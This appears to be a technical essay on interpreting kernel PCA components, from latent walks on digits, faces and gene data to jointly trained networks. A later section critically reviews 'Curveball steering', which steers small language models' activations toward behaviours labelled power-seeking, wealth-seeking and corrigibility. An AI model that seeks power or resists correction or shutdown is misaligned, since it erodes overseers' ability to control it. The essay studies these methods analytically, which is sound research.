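$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

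Simon and colleagues also require every combination of factor values to be possible. In their example, the position of a ball on a rectangular field can be given by distances along the two sides, or by a distance and an angle from one point. Both descriptions satisfy the perpendicularity condition, but only the distances along the sides can vary freely while keeping the ball on the field. Under these conditions and some technical ones, they prove that the data determine the factors up to their order and scale. On artificial data, models trained to satisfy the main condition recovered the factors much better than models trained without it.

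Slant and width could meet the main condition. Widening a zero that is symmetrical about its long axis changes both sides equally, while tilting it changes them in opposite ways, so the two changes are perpendicular in pixel space. Brightness and lighting direction in the face photographs fail the other condition, because no photograph combines full brightness with strong side light.

The proof still doesn't cover kernel PCA. Kernel PCA's components are perpendicular and have fixed directions in the feature space, whereas the directions in the proof lie in pixel space and can change from one image to the next. Anyone who names a component "slant" therefore needs evidence beyond the images used to find it.

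### Measures that do not rely on the eye

The most direct evidence is a correlation between real examples' coordinates and a recorded label, like the lamp's angle or the ECG intervals in earlier sections. MNIST has no labels for slant, but one can compute it from the pixels. Let $I$ be a pixel's brightness, and let $x$ and $y$ be its horizontal and vertical distance from the centre of the ink. Then

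$$\text{slant} = \frac{\sum x\,y\,I}{\sum y^2\, I}$$

gives the average sideways shift of the ink per unit of height. If the second digit component represents slant, this number should rise or fall steadily with the second coordinate among the 1,000 ones.

One should also correlate slant with the other nine components, and the chosen component with rival properties such as stroke length. If another component correlates with slant almost as strongly, slant is spread over more than one component. Plotting the points also helps, because a U-shaped relation can have a correlation of zero. For heartbeats, the number of patients matters more than the number of beats. With eight patients and one average per patient, a correlation of 0.7 or stronger would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

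When no label exists, one can ask which input variables a coordinate responds to. Briscik, Dillies and Déjean (2023), in *Improvement of variables interpretability in kernel PCA*, do this with a method called KPCA-IG, which needs neither pictures nor a decoder. It calculates how fast each coordinate changes when a single variable changes. For the Gaussian kernel, the slope of coordinate $j$ with respect to variable $m$ is

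$$\frac{\partial z_j(x)}{\partial x_m} = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_{ij}\, k(x, x_i)\,(x_m - x_{i,m}),$$

where $x_{i,m}$ is the value of variable $m$ in example $i$. The method combines the slopes of the $q$ retained components and averages over the examples:

$$r_m = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{q} \left(\frac{\partial z_j(x_i)}{\partial x_m}\right)^{2}} .$$

Variables with a high $r_m$ influence the examples' positions the most. The average is necessary because the slope varies between examples. For the numbers −1, 0 and 1, the first coordinate is eight times as steep at 0 as at 1.

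Briscik and colleagues tested the ranking on measurements of gene activity. They kept only the highest-ranked genes, grouped the patients with a standard clustering method, and compared the groups with the known classes. The table shows the results with 150 genes. The last two columns compare the ranking's running time with that of an older kernel PCA method, which shuffles one variable at a time and measures how much the kernel matrix changes.

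| Dataset | Patients | Genes | Accuracy of KPCA-IG | Best of three other methods | Time of KPCA-IG | Time of shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 50 | 4,434 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 3 s | 621 s |
| Carcinom | 174 | 9,182 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 31 s | 7,938 s |
| GPL93 | 165 | 12,626 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 40 s | 17,691 s |

KPCA-IG was about as accurate as the best alternative and hundreds of times faster than shuffling, but it was less accurate in some settings. With only ten genes on the Glioma data, for example, its accuracy was 0.42, compared with 0.50 for the best method.

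They also applied it to 257 liver samples with 54,613 measurements each, where the first two kernel components showed separate groups. Using only the highest-ranked genes kept the groups further apart than using randomly ranked genes. The second gene on the list, TTC36, was more active in samples without cancer, and earlier research suggests that it suppresses liver tumours. Many of the other top 25 also appear in cancer research, but so many genes have some published link to cancer that a random 25 would include several, and Briscik and colleagues don't report how many. Four of the 25, including the top-ranked one, showed no difference in activity between the groups.

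A ranking of variables is more useful for genes than for images, because a gene has a name and a known function, whereas a single pixel means little on its own. The sum of squares also discards the signs of the slopes, which are needed to recognize slant. For images, it makes more sense to show the slopes of one component at one example as a picture. If the component responds to slant, the picture for a digit 1 should show positive slopes along one side of the stroke and negative slopes along the other, with the sides swapping between the top and the bottom.

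### A protocol

To test a reading, the analyst should set aside part of the collection before fitting kernel PCA, then write the reading down before looking at any further examples. "Component 2 is slant" is too vague to be proved wrong. A better version is "as the second coordinate rises, the 1s lean further to the right, and their length and thickness stay the same". The analyst should also write down at least one rival reading, such as stroke length.

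Then people who don't know the reading should name the walk. They should see it from several starting examples, in random order and sometimes reversed, and be allowed to say they see no pattern. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) provides an example of this kind of task, in which 72 participants named sets of images in one or two words or wrote "no pattern". Someone who doesn't know which walk each name belongs to should then judge whether the names match the written reading.

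A second group can test the direction of the change. In *EEGFaceSem* (2026), an annotator saw two generated images that differed in one intended attribute, placed in random left-right order, and chose the one that showed the attribute more clearly, or "same" if the difference was too subtle to judge. A second annotator repeated 480 of the comparisons, and the two annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a walk, each pair would be two positions from the same starting example. With 20 pairs and no "same" option, someone who guesses has a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right.

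These two tests still depend on the decoder, so people should also be able to use the written reading to predict the coordinates of real scans left out of the fit. A participant sees two scans of the digit one and decides, using only the reading, which has the higher second coordinate. Both scans should show the same digit, because otherwise the difference between zeros and ones could reveal the answer. With 40 separate pairs, guessing produces 26 or more correct answers about 4 per cent of the time. Another participant should do the same with the rival reading. If stroke length predicts the coordinates as well as slant does, it is still unclear which of the two the component should be named after.

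The last comparison is with walks in random directions. With the smoother, a walk in any direction produces plausible digits that change gradually, and people may well find names for those changes too. A random direction for the digit walk can come from ten numbers drawn from a normal distribution and scaled so that their squares sum to one. In the coordinates that Winant and colleagues use, every component has the same spread, so equal steps are comparable in all directions. The random walks should have the same starting examples, decoder and number of pictures as the component walk, and the people naming the changes shouldn't know which walks are random.

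If a component is no easier to name than 19 random directions, it has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the most consistent names. The comparison is slightly biased against the component, because a random direction in the space of ten components has, on average, a tenth of its squared length along that component. If people agree just as well on names for the random walks, their agreement on "slant" is no reason to think that the second component is special.

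## What changes when the walk runs through a trained neural network?

The walks on digits, faces and heartbeats involved no trained model, but other researchers have added neural networks to the method. Some train the feature map and the decoder as networks, together with the components. Others fit kernel PCA to the activations of a trained language model and shift those activations while the model generates text. In both cases, the positions on a walk depend on what a network has learned.

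### Training the networks and the components together

In a jointly trained model, an encoder network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and a decoder network $\psi$ turns such lists back into images. The kernel is the inner product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(y)$, so training the encoder changes the kernel. All the jointly trained models described here are trained to find perpendicular components that keep most of the variance of $\phi(x)$ and a decoder that reconstructs the images well.

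Pandey, Schreurs and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Representation Learning and Generation with Manifold Optimization*, write this as a single minimisation:

$$\min_{U,\,\phi,\,\psi}\;\; \frac{c}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left\lVert x_i - \psi\!\left(UU^\top\phi(x_i)\right)\right\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \left\lVert \phi(x_i) - UU^\top\phi(x_i)\right\rVert^2, \qquad U^\top U = I .$$

Each column of $U$ is a component, and multiplying by $UU^\top$ removes whatever the components can't represent. The first sum is the decoder's error on the images, the second is the variance that the components miss, and $c$ sets the balance between them. The set of all such matrices $U$ is a Stiefel manifold, which gives the model its name, the Stiefel restricted kernel machine. An earlier model, Gen-RKM (generative restricted kernel machine), instead solves an eigenvalue problem for every small batch of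 training images, which takes longer and can be numerically unstable.

$U$ appears only in the product $UU^\top$, and rotating the columns of $U$ among themselves doesn't change that product. Training therefore finds a subspace of the feature space but no particular axes within it. Pandey and colleagues choose the axes afterwards by running PCA on the encoder's outputs.

Different encoders can also spread the same data out differently, which brings back the ambiguity between slant and width that Locatello and colleagues' proof implies. One encoder could spread handwritten zeros out most along slant, and another along a mixture of slant and width, with a decoder that undoes the mixing. Both models would have the same errors, but component 1 would be slant in the first and the mixture in the second.

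Some versions of the model add random noise to the latent coordinates before decoding. The noise damages the pictures less if the encoder spreads images out most along the factors that affect the most pixels, so training may favor keeping those factors separate from the rest.

The researchers wanted each component to change the image in a direction perpendicular to the changes from the others, as in the proof by Simon and colleagues. They tested this on 50 images from each of three artificial datasets, using a score that is 0 if the changes are perpendicular on average. The best version scored between 0.17 and 0.23, and randomly chosen directions scored between 0.61 and 0.72. This comparison is too easy because the random directions came from the whole 50-dimensional feature space, while the decoder had trained only on positions on a surface of three to six dimensions. Randomly rotated axes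 within that surface would have been a fairer baseline. The score also averages over the images first, so positive and negative overlaps can cancel out.

A walk in this model decodes the positions $\psi(t\,u_j)$, where $u_j$ is column $j$ of $U$. One of the three datasets was 3D Shapes, which has 480,000 computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. Six factors vary: the colours of the floor, the wall and the object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Component 1 changed the colour of the floor and component 6 the size of the object. Pandey and colleagues attribute this order to the number of pixels each factor affects, so changes to large areas still came first with a trained network, as they did with kernel PCA on faces. Floor colour, wall colour and orientation each had their own component, while the other factors were slightly mixed. The researchers gave the model six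 components because they knew there were six factors, but nobody would know the number of factors for ordinary photographs.

They also tested whether including the components in training matters, by comparing joint training with an ordinary autoencoder followed by PCA on 8,000 pictures in which four factors varied. The disentanglement score is high if each coordinate captures at most one factor, and the completeness score is high if each factor can be captured by a single coordinate.

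| Method | Minutes per pass through the data | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-RKM | 9.21 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Stiefel restricted kernel machine, no noise | 3.01 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Autoencoder, then PCA | 2.87 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Joint training helped, though not by much on disentanglement. The last row's scores are lower because the encoder must have learned a different arrangement. The scores measure how well a regression can predict the factors from the coordinates, which doesn't involve the decoder. Pandey and colleagues instead attribute the lower scores to the decoder, which was not trained with the axes that PCA chose.

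A walk through a jointly trained model shows a network that its designers trained to have tidy components. An ordinary network trained on the same pictures may arrange the pictures less tidily, and only the last row of the table applies to such a network.

### Deep kernel PCA and FactorVAE

*Deep Kernel Principal Component Analysis for Multi-Level Feature Learning* (Tonin, Tao and colleagues, 2023) stacks several levels of kernel PCA. The first level takes the images as input, and each later level takes the coordinates from the level before. Later levels also influence earlier ones, because training solves all of their eigenvalue equations at once.

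They compared walks in a two-level model with walks in FactorVAE, a variational autoencoder whose training penalises dependence between the latent coordinates. On 3D Shapes, the first level's components changed the colours of the wall and floor, and the second level's changed the object, for example its size or orientation. The object's size hardly varied in FactorVAE's walks. On Cars3D, a set of car pictures, deep kernel PCA used separate components for the type of car, the camera's height and the camera's horizontal angle, whereas FactorVAE mixed the angle with the other two.

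According to an appendix, the dominant factors would have obscured those that affect few pixels, so the researchers trained the components for these smaller factors on a subset of pictures in which the dominant factors stayed constant. Choosing such a subset requires labels, so the neat division between background and object comes partly from how the researchers selected the pictures. They don't say whether FactorVAE had the same help.

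In this model, the reconstruction error compares each image with $\psi(\phi(x))$, which bypasses the components. The decoder is therefore trained on the encoder's complete outputs, but a walk supplies only the part that the components represent. The Stiefel model avoids this mismatch because its reconstruction error includes the multiplication by $UU^\top$.

Tonin and colleagues compared the methods numerically using the interventional robustness score (IRS), which is high if a coordinate linked to one factor stays nearly constant whenever that factor does, however the other factors vary. With 200 training images, deep kernel PCA did well overall and clearly beat the variational autoencoders on Cars3D. They then applied it, still trained on only 200 images, to the full datasets. Its average score was higher than that of FactorVAE and two other autoencoders, which had trained on all the images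 (17,568 for Cars3D and 480,000 for 3D Shapes).

This measure doesn't require different coordinates to represent different factors. If every coordinate followed only the floor colour, each would be perfectly robust, even though none represented the other five factors.

The scores also come from a different model than the walks. The walks used a convolutional network, whereas the scored model had two levels with linear kernels. Let the columns of $H_1$ and $H_2$ hold the coordinates that the two levels assign to the training images. With the scaling constants set to 1, as in the experiments, the equations of the scored model are

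$$\left(K + H_2H_2^\top\right)H_1 = H_1\Lambda_1, \qquad H_1H_1^\top H_2 = H_2\Lambda_2, \qquad H_1^\top H_1 = H_2^\top H_2 = I .$$

The matrix $H_1H_1^\top$ leaves every combination of the first level's components unchanged and turns everything perpendicular to them into zero. Its leading eigenvalues are therefore all equal to 1, and any rotation of the first level's components solves the second equation. If both levels have the same number of components, as they did here, then $H_2H_2^\top = H_1H_1^\top$, and the first equation becomes

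$$K H_1 = H_1(\Lambda_1 - I).$$

This is the eigenvalue problem of ordinary kernel PCA with every eigenvalue increased by 1, so an exact solution that keeps the leading components consists of the ordinary components and a second set of arbitrary mixtures of them. With a linear kernel, the ordinary components are those of linear PCA. The good scores may reflect properties of PCA and the IRS, and they are not evidence that depth helps.

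The same caution applies to the claim that deep kernel PCA puts more variance into its first components. Tonin and colleagues prove this for a case in which the second level subtracts the same number from every eigenvalue and leaves the components unchanged. If the eigenvalues are 3, 2 and 1, the first component accounts for 50 per cent of the variance. Subtracting 0.5 from each raises this to 56 per cent, but a walk along the component would look the same. In an experiment with Gaussian kernels on both levels, the first component's share rose from about 8 to about 20 per cent. The proof doesn't cover this experiment, so the components may have changed.

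Stacking levels can also make the result depend on chance, because training a deep version of kernel PCA often starts from random values, whereas ordinary kernel PCA needs no random seed. In their earlier work on a two-layer model, Tonin and colleagues found that a non-random starting point made the results much more reproducible. The model was also less sensitive to its settings than a β-VAE, and performed about as well with few training images. Anyone who names a component of a jointly trained model should check that it reappears when training starts from different random values.

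### Walking past the last example

In *Generative Kernel Spectral Clustering*, Winant and colleagues train a similar pair of networks to sort images into groups, then walk from the centre of the latent space out through each group. They tested the model with ten latent coordinates on 18,732 MNIST scans of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and with 40 on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing.

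The objective again rewards variance along the components and accurate reconstruction. Like spectral clustering, it gives more weight to images that resemble few others. In spectral clustering, the images' coordinates tend to lie along straight lines, one for each cluster.

The variance term depends only on the length of the coordinate vector $e_i = U^\top\phi(x_i)$, and rotating the axes doesn't change a length. The reconstruction term contains $U$ only through $UU^\top$. The solution is therefore free up to a rotation, which can spread the information about the clusters over all the coordinates. To prevent this, the researchers fix $k$ directions $s_1, \dots, s_k$ in advance, as far apart as possible, in the first $k-1$ coordinates. For three digits, these are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They then add the cluster loss

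$$\sum_{i} \min_{c}\left(1 - \cos(e'_i, s_c)\right),$$

where $e'_i$ contains the first $k-1$ coordinates of image $i$. The loss is zero if every image lies exactly on one of the lines. The researchers leave it out for the first 10 rounds of training on the digits and the first 32 on clothing, so that the networks don't form groups around arbitrary features.

Clean, well-separated lines in a plot of this latent space are therefore weak evidence that the data have such groups, because training is designed to produce them. For FashionMNIST, the cluster loss fixes only nine of the 40 axes, and rotating the other 31 among themselves doesn't change the objective. Winant and colleagues walked along the first of these 31 and found a change from sleeveless tops to tops with T-shirt sleeves. The paper describes no step that determines this axis, so another training run could easily give a different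 mixture of changes.

The walks along the cluster lines continue past the last real example. The researchers argue that this exaggerates a cluster's characteristic features, making the two legs of a pair of trousers more distinct and the shoulder straps of a dress stand out more. They write that existing methods cannot do this. However, the affine decoder and linear PCA also continue past the data.

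The exaggeration could also come from the decoder. Many decoders consist of piecewise linear units followed by a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-a})$, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The Stiefel model has such a decoder, but Winant and colleagues don't specify theirs. Far enough along any straight line, the sigmoid's input $a$ for each pixel changes at a constant rate, so almost every pixel eventually becomes black or white.

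Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have a brightness of 0.5 at the centre of the latent space, and 0.6 and 0.4 at the last real example. If the values that the network converts into brightness keep changing at the same rate, the pixels reach 0.77 and 0.23 at three times that distance, and 0.88 and 0.12 at five times, so a faint difference becomes a sharp edge. This effect alone would make the gap between two trouser legs stand out more, even if no real pair of trousers looked like that.

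The exaggerated picture may still have the right content, because the pixels that brighten are the ones already getting brighter among the real examples. But the real examples already show that trend, and beyond them there is nothing to check the decoder against. One test is to keep the encoder and the components fixed, train several new decoders from different random starting values, and continue the same walk with each. A feature that only one decoder exaggerates comes from that decoder. Agreement among the decoders would be weaker evidence that a feature comes from the data, since decoders with the same design may extrapolate in the same way.

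Winant and colleagues concluded from the walks on the digits that thinner digits are harder to cluster. The generated digits get thicker with distance from the centre, but the model assigns images to clusters by angle, not distance, so a thin digit close to the centre can be a perfect member of its cluster. The conclusion could still be right, because points near the centre change their angle more easily. One can test it without generated pictures by measuring the stroke thickness of the 18,732 real scans and comparing it with their angles to the nearest cluster line.

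### Steering a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation steering means changing these numbers while the model runs to change what it writes. The usual method collects activations from texts that show a behaviour and from texts that don't, takes the difference between the two averages, and adds a multiple of that difference to new activations.

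Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, replace this straight shift with a walk in the latent space of kernel PCA:

1. Collect one layer's activations for thousands of texts with and without the behaviour.
2. Fit kernel PCA with 20 components and a polynomial kernel, $(x^\top y + b)^p$, where $p$ is 2 or 3.
3. Average the latent coordinates of each group, and let $\hat z$ be the direction from the average without the behaviour to the average with it, scaled to length one.
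4. For each new token, compute the coordinates $a$ of the current activation $A$, move to $a + \alpha\hat z$, and decode the result.
5. Add back the part of $A$ that the decoder loses, which is the difference between $A$ and the decoded version of $a$.

With $\psi$ as the decoder, the last two steps combine into

$$A_{\text{new}} = A + \psi(a + \alpha\hat z) - \psi(a).$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, the activation doesn't change, no matter how inaccurate the decoder is. This precaution is sensible because 20 coordinates can't hold all the information the model needs to finish a sentence.

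The formula also shows that any bending of the path comes from the decoder, as it did with the digits. An affine decoder would turn the difference $\psi(a + \alpha\hat z) - \psi(a)$ into $\alpha$ times a vector that is the same for every activation, which is ordinary linear steering. The choice of decoder is therefore crucial, but the paper is unclear about which one it uses. An appendix describes kernel ridge regression for the language models, then adds that a kernel smoother was more stable for steering. The two behave very differently when $\alpha$ is large. The smoother weights the examples by their distance in latent coordinates, so its output settles on the example furthest along $\hat z$. Regression with a polynomial kernel produces a change that grows like $\alpha^p$.

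Raval and colleagues tested eight behaviours on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For four of them, the model chose between two answers, and the table gives the reported gain, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer matching the behaviour. For the other four, another language model scored free responses from 0 to 100. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction or shutdown by human operators.

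| Behaviour | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigible | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

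Curveball steering outperformed linear steering less consistently than claimed in the abstract. It did better in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but in only three of the eight with free responses. Linear steering won four of the free-response comparisons, including rudeness in Llama by a wide margin, and one was a tie.

Some entries in the table seem too large to be gains. An average gain of 100 points on this scale would mean that every response scored 0 before steering and 100 afterwards. A gain of 93.4 points would mean that Phi originally gave the corrigible answer at most 6.6 per cent of the time. The paper defines the probability measure once as a change and once as a maximum, so some entries may be final values rather than gains. The table also has no measure of whether the steered text still made sense.

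The two methods may also move the activation by different distances. Linear steering moves it by exactly $\alpha$, whereas the distance under Curveball steering depends on the decoder. Linear steering barely affected any of the four choices in Phi, which is consistent with the shifts being too small for that model. The paper describes no comparison in which both methods move the activations equally far, so it is unclear how much of Curveball steering's advantage comes from the curved path.

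### Is the space of activations curved?

Raval and colleagues argue that curved paths work better because the activations lie on a curved surface. To measure the curvature, they trained variational autoencoders on the activations and took 500 random pairs. For each pair, they divided the length of the shortest path that the decoder can trace between the two activations by the straight-line distance between their latent coordinates. They take ratios well above 1 as evidence against a linear structure.

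However, the path length is in units of activation, while the straight-line distance is in units of the autoencoder's latent space. If a decoder multiplied every latent coordinate by 5, the space would be flat but every ratio would be 5. A large ratio shows that the decoder stretches distances, which it can do without curving the space. Dividing the path length by the straight-line distance between the two decoded activations would fix this.

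They also tested both methods on artificial data whose curvature they controlled. The points lay on patches of a sphere of radius $10/\kappa$, which a random linear map placed in 512 dimensions. At curvatures $\kappa$ above 10, Curveball steering kept points three times closer to the data than linear steering did. But at $\kappa = 20$ the sphere has a radius of only 0.5, and the steering strength went up to 20, so a straight shift of that size goes far past the sphere unless the random map enlarged it considerably. The result is largely due to the researchers' choice to decode with a kernel smoother for this test, because its averages stay near the data however large $\alpha$ is.

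In a more useful analysis of Llama, the researchers measured how far Curveball steering moved each activation, and correlated this with the activation's distance from its partner in the other group. The correlation was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking, and Curveball steering won all three comparisons. The correlation was between 0 and 0.14 for the four kinds of free response and −0.42 for corrigibility, and Curveball steering won only one of those five. The researchers suggest checking this correlation before choosing a method. The rule is plausible, but it comes from eight behaviours in one model, and they noticed it after seeing the results.

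Raval and colleagues cite other evidence of curved structure in language models, from studies in which the activations for the days of the week trace a circle and those of models doing modular arithmetic trace a helix. A walk along a single component would cut across the circle, as it would with the photographs taken around a car, and pass through positions that don't correspond to any day.

### Influence and meaning

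When an analyst steers a language model by shifting its activations along a direction, the model continues its computation from the new position, and the analyst can count how often its answers change. The walks on handwritten digits don't allow this test, because the analyst can only look at the decoded picture. If a direction changes the answers much more often than random shifts of the same length do, the model's answers are especially sensitive to that direction, even if no one can describe what it represents.

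This doesn't tell us what a kernel principal component represents, because Curveball steering doesn't move along a single component. It moves along $\hat z$, which combines all 20 components in the proportions that best match the labels' averages, so the labels determine the direction. Raval and colleagues don't name any individual component or report the effect of moving along one.

Even if a direction affects behaviour, it may not represent the trait it is labelled with. One of the paper's sample questions for power-seeking asks whether the model would like access to users' preferences and chat history. The answer that counts as power-seeking begins with "Yes", and the other declines. In the sample question for corrigibility, the developers announce an update that will change the model, and the matching answer agrees to cooperate. Both matching answers accept what the question proposes.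 A direction that represented agreeing with proposals would therefore raise both scores, even though a system that wanted power would be unlikely to welcome changes to itself.

One could separate these explanations with questions in which the power-seeking answer is a refusal, for example when someone asks the model to give up its access. If steering towards power-seeking makes the model refuse more often, the label is more credible. If steering makes it agree instead, the direction probably represents agreement. It would also help to measure corrigibility while steering along the power-seeking direction.

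A direction can also have a clear meaning but no effect on the answers, because later layers may ignore the information it carries. A large enough shift, meanwhile, can change the answers merely by producing activations that never occur in normal use. Interpreting a direction therefore also requires evidence from runs without steering, such as whether texts with a higher coordinate show more of the behaviour.

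Kernel PCA of activations suits such an experiment well because the same fit provides both coordinates for unmodified texts and directions for steering. An analyst could move the activations the same distance along each of the 20 components separately and measure all eight behaviours each time. Even if no component had any effect, about eight of these 160 comparisons would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Any apparent link between a component and a behaviour would therefore need a second test on new questions.
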